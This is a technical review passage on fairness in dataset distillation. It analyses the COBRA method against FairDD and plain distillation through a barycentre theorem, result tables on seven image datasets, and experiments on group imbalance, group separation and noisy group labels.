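Moslemi and colleagues argue that combining the groups first is better than adding up losses, because separate losses can pull the updates in different directions. For squared distance the order makes no difference. If m is the mean of K group averages and v is the synthetic average,

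Σ_a ‖Φ_a − v‖² = K · ‖v − m‖² + Σ_a ‖Φ_a − m‖².

The last term does not depend on v, so both methods push the synthetic images in the same direction at every step. Because DM uses squared distance, any difference between FairDD and COBRA on DM must come from step sizes, batches or other implementation details. Gradient matching often uses other distances, for which the directions can differ.

### What the theorem guarantees

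COBRA's theorem compares the group that is worst represented under each target. Let e be the vector from the equal-weight target to the group farthest from it, and s the vector from the equal-weight target to the pooled one. The theorem's condition is

⟨e, s⟩ ≤ 0,

meaning that the pooled target does not lie in the direction of that farthest group. The squared distance from the pooled target to the group is then

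‖e − s‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖s‖² − 2⟨e, s⟩ ≥ ‖e‖²,

so the largest error under equal weights is no larger than under pooling. With two groups the condition always holds, because both are equally far from the midpoint and the pooled target cannot lie towards both.

With three groups, equal weights can increase the largest error. For example, if the groups are at 0, 1 and 10, with shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, the pooled target is 5.25 and its largest error is 5.25. The equal-weight target is 3.67, which is 6.33 away from the group at 10. Equal weights hurt this group, which is both isolated and the largest. The example also contradicts the paper's lay summary, which describes the equal-weight target as equally close to every group, because that is true of two groups but not, in general, of three.

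The theorem bounds errors in the averages but not the gap between the groups in a trained classifier's decisions, so only experiments support the link to equalized odds.

### Results on seven datasets

Moslemi and colleagues distilled each dataset into 10, 50 or 100 synthetic images per class with four methods: DM, two kinds of gradient matching (DC and IDC), and CAFE, which matches features inside the network. They trained a new network on each synthetic set and averaged the results of ten runs. Five of the datasets have artificial groups. In C-MNIST (digits) and C-FMNIST (clothing), 90% of the images in each class share one colour, either on the object or in the background. In CIFAR10-S, the images in each class are either mostly in colour or mostly grey.

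The other two datasets contain faces. On UTKFace, the network predicts one of three age bands, and the groups are four races. On BFFHQ, it predicts young or old, and 99.5% of the images in each class show people of the same gender.

The results below are for DM with 50 images per class. The gap is the largest difference between two groups' accuracy on the same class, in percentage points, and the second number is overall accuracy in per cent.

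| Dataset | Plain DM | FairDD | COBRA | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MNIST, object colour | 100 / 60 | 11 / 96 | 8 / 97 | 10 / 98 |
| C-MNIST, background colour | 100 / 49 | 8 / 96 | 7 / 97 | 10 / 98 |
| C-FMNIST, object colour | 100 / 50 | 26 / 81 | 21 / 83 | 78 / 83 |
| C-FMNIST, background colour | 100 / 37 | 25 / 79 | 21 / 80 | 91 / 78 |
| CIFAR10-S | 73 / 45 | 25 / 58 | 17 / 58 | 49 / 70 |
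| UTKFace | 54 / 72 | 39 / 74 | 35 / 75 | 44 / 83 |
| BFFHQ | 60 / 63 | 24 / 73 | 15 / 72 | 64 / 73 |

Equal weights shrank the gap in every case and usually raised accuracy. Across all methods and sizes, COBRA had a smaller gap than FairDD in 75 of 84 comparisons.

Part of that lead may be due to FairDD performing worse in this study than in its original paper. For DM on CIFAR10-S with 100 images per class, Moslemi and colleagues report a gap of 25 points for FairDD and 9 for COBRA, while the FairDD paper reports 15 for FairDD. On BFFHQ with ten images per class, the FairDD paper reports a gap of 15.8 for FairDD, almost the same as COBRA's 15.7.

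The accuracy gains depend on the test sets, in which all groups are equally common. A classifier that judged age by gender alone would be right on 99.5% of the BFFHQ training images and half of the test images. Giving the groups equal weight in training corrects for this difference in group proportions, the effect that Asiaee and Aryan warn about. That also explains how 100 synthetic images can match the accuracy of 19,200 real ones. On test data with the same proportions as the training data, the plain method would score much higher.

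Neither paper's main tables compare against a random subset of real images with equal numbers from each group, the simple method that did well at small sizes in the previous section.

COBRA with DM was less accurate than training on the full data, by amounts that varied widely. On CIFAR10-S the gap was 25 points with 10 images per class, 12 with 50 and 7 with 100. On UTKFace it was 13, 9 and 7 points at the same sizes. On C-MNIST it was about one point with 50 images per class.

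### Where distillation widened the gap

Moslemi and colleagues write that distillation amplifies any bias in the original data. The plain methods did have a larger gap than full training in 71 of their 84 cases, but 11 of the 13 exceptions were among the twelve plain results on BFFHQ. The training images in BFFHQ are so one-sided that full training already produces a very unfair classifier, with a gap of 64 points.

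A gap can be small because the network learned almost nothing. Plain IDC with 100 images per class had a gap of 7 points on BFFHQ, but its accuracy was 51%, close to chance for two classes. When Moslemi and colleagues adapted COBRA to a method that imitates the whole course of training, the gap on BFFHQ fell from 33 to 9 points and accuracy fell from 62% to 52%.

For plain DM on CIFAR10-S, the gap between groups grew with the size of the synthetic set, from 17 points with one image per class to 56 with ten and 83 with 100, although both papers say that smaller sets amplify bias more. The network trained on one image per class had 24% accuracy, which is too low for its results to differ much between groups.

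Other studies also report mixed results. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* that distillation amplified misleading colours and backgrounds but suppressed misleading image corruption. Giving less weight to images in crowded parts of the data raised accuracy on C-MNIST from 23.8% to 91.5%. Han, Shen and colleagues concluded from an experiment on text in *Towards Fair Dataset Distillation for Text Classification* that plain distillation preserves the bias of the dataset. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *FairGC* that condensed versions of graph data, such as social networks, often amplify differences between groups. They reduce these differences by matching the joint distribution of labels and sensitive attributes.

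### Varying imbalance and separation

In two further experiments on CIFAR10-S, with 50 images per class, Moslemi and colleagues vary the two causes separately. The first changes the larger group's share of each class. The second fixes that share at 80% and makes the smaller group's images look increasingly different from the larger group's. Level 1 swaps the colour channels, level 2 adds a line, level 3 adds noise and a second line, and level 4 also rotates the image and turns it into a negative. The table shows the gap in points for DM.

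| Setting | Plain DM | FairDD | COBRA | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share 60% | 27 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Share 70% | 44 | 13 | 11 | 26 |
| Share 85% | 79 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| Separation 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separation 1 | 46 | 16 | 8 | 27 |
| Separation 2 | 62 | 13 | 9 | 40 |
| Separation 4 | 75 | 20 | 20 | 59 |

The results for plain distillation fit the simple model quite well. In that model, the groups' errors differ by (2p − 1) · d, where p is the larger group's share and d is the distance between the groups. The model predicts that this gap grows by a factor of 3.5 as p rises from 60% to 85%, and the measured gap grew by a factor of 2.9. But the gap under full training grew at least as fast, so much of the increase comes from the data rather than distillation.

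Another weakness of the separation test is that noise and rotation make the images harder to recognise. The accuracy of full training fell from 87% to 63%. Moslemi and colleagues therefore ran a second version, with ten images per class, that only shifts the smaller group's colours by a constant amount. Full training kept an accuracy of about 72% and a gap of 51 to 52 points at every level. Plain DM's gap rose from 61 to 68 points, which supports the claim that separation alone harms distillation. COBRA's gap was far smaller but also rose, from 16 points at the first level to 29 at the fourth.

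### Do equal weights settle the conflict between groups?

Equal weights correct for the groups' sizes but do not bring the groups closer together. In the two-group example, each group's error is half the distance between them. If the two groups need different rules, the midpoint may suit neither, and accuracy can be poor for both groups even when the gap in accuracy between them is small.

Moslemi and colleagues raise a version of this objection against methods that only equalise the groups' sizes. When several groups lie close together, the average is near them and represents the others poorly. The objection also applies to COBRA, because its default barycentre is the plain mean. Moslemi and colleagues argue that their target is the best compromise between the groups, and that it works better than standard remedies applied before, during or after distillation. With DM and ten images per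 class, however, COBRA had smaller gaps than reweighting the loss during distillation on CIFAR10-S (20 points against 26) and C-MNIST (13 against 14), but a larger one on BFFHQ (16 against 14).

Moslemi and colleagues tried five other definitions of the centre that could treat an isolated group better, but none was consistently better. One that limits the influence of distant groups lowered the gap on CIFAR10-S from 20 to 15 points but raised it on BFFHQ from 16 to 26. They conclude that the gains come mainly from aligning to a shared centre, and that the distance is a setting to tune for each dataset.

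Giving small groups still more weight can leave larger groups with the higher error. When Zhou and colleagues also weighted each group's loss by the inverse of its size, the gap on CIFAR10-S with 50 images per class rose from 18 to 63 points. In the two-group example, those weights move the target from 5 to 9, so the larger group has an error of 9 and the smaller one an error of 1.

Group balance may not fully explain COBRA's gains. Moslemi and colleagues tested its robustness by replacing half of the group labels with wrong ones. On C-MNIST with coloured backgrounds, COBRA's gap was 18 points, against 13 with correct labels and 100 for plain DM. But with that many errors, most images labelled as a rare colour actually have the common one, so the common colour makes up about 84% of the equal-weight target, compared with 90% of the pooled average and 10% when the labels are correct. A drop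 from 90% to 84% should not remove most of the gap, so either another part of the method helps or the experiment did not work as described.

Wrong labels did more damage on BFFHQ. With 10% of them wrong, COBRA's gap rose from 16 to 26 points, and its accuracy fell slightly below plain DM's. When only three quarters of the labels were available and clustering supplied the rest, COBRA's gap was 35 points, compared with 45 for plain DM.

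Separate synthetic images for each group would avoid the compromise, because each set could match its own group's average. Each image would also keep its group label, so a user could still apply a fairness constraint later. With ten colours, though, a budget of ten images per class would leave one image per group.
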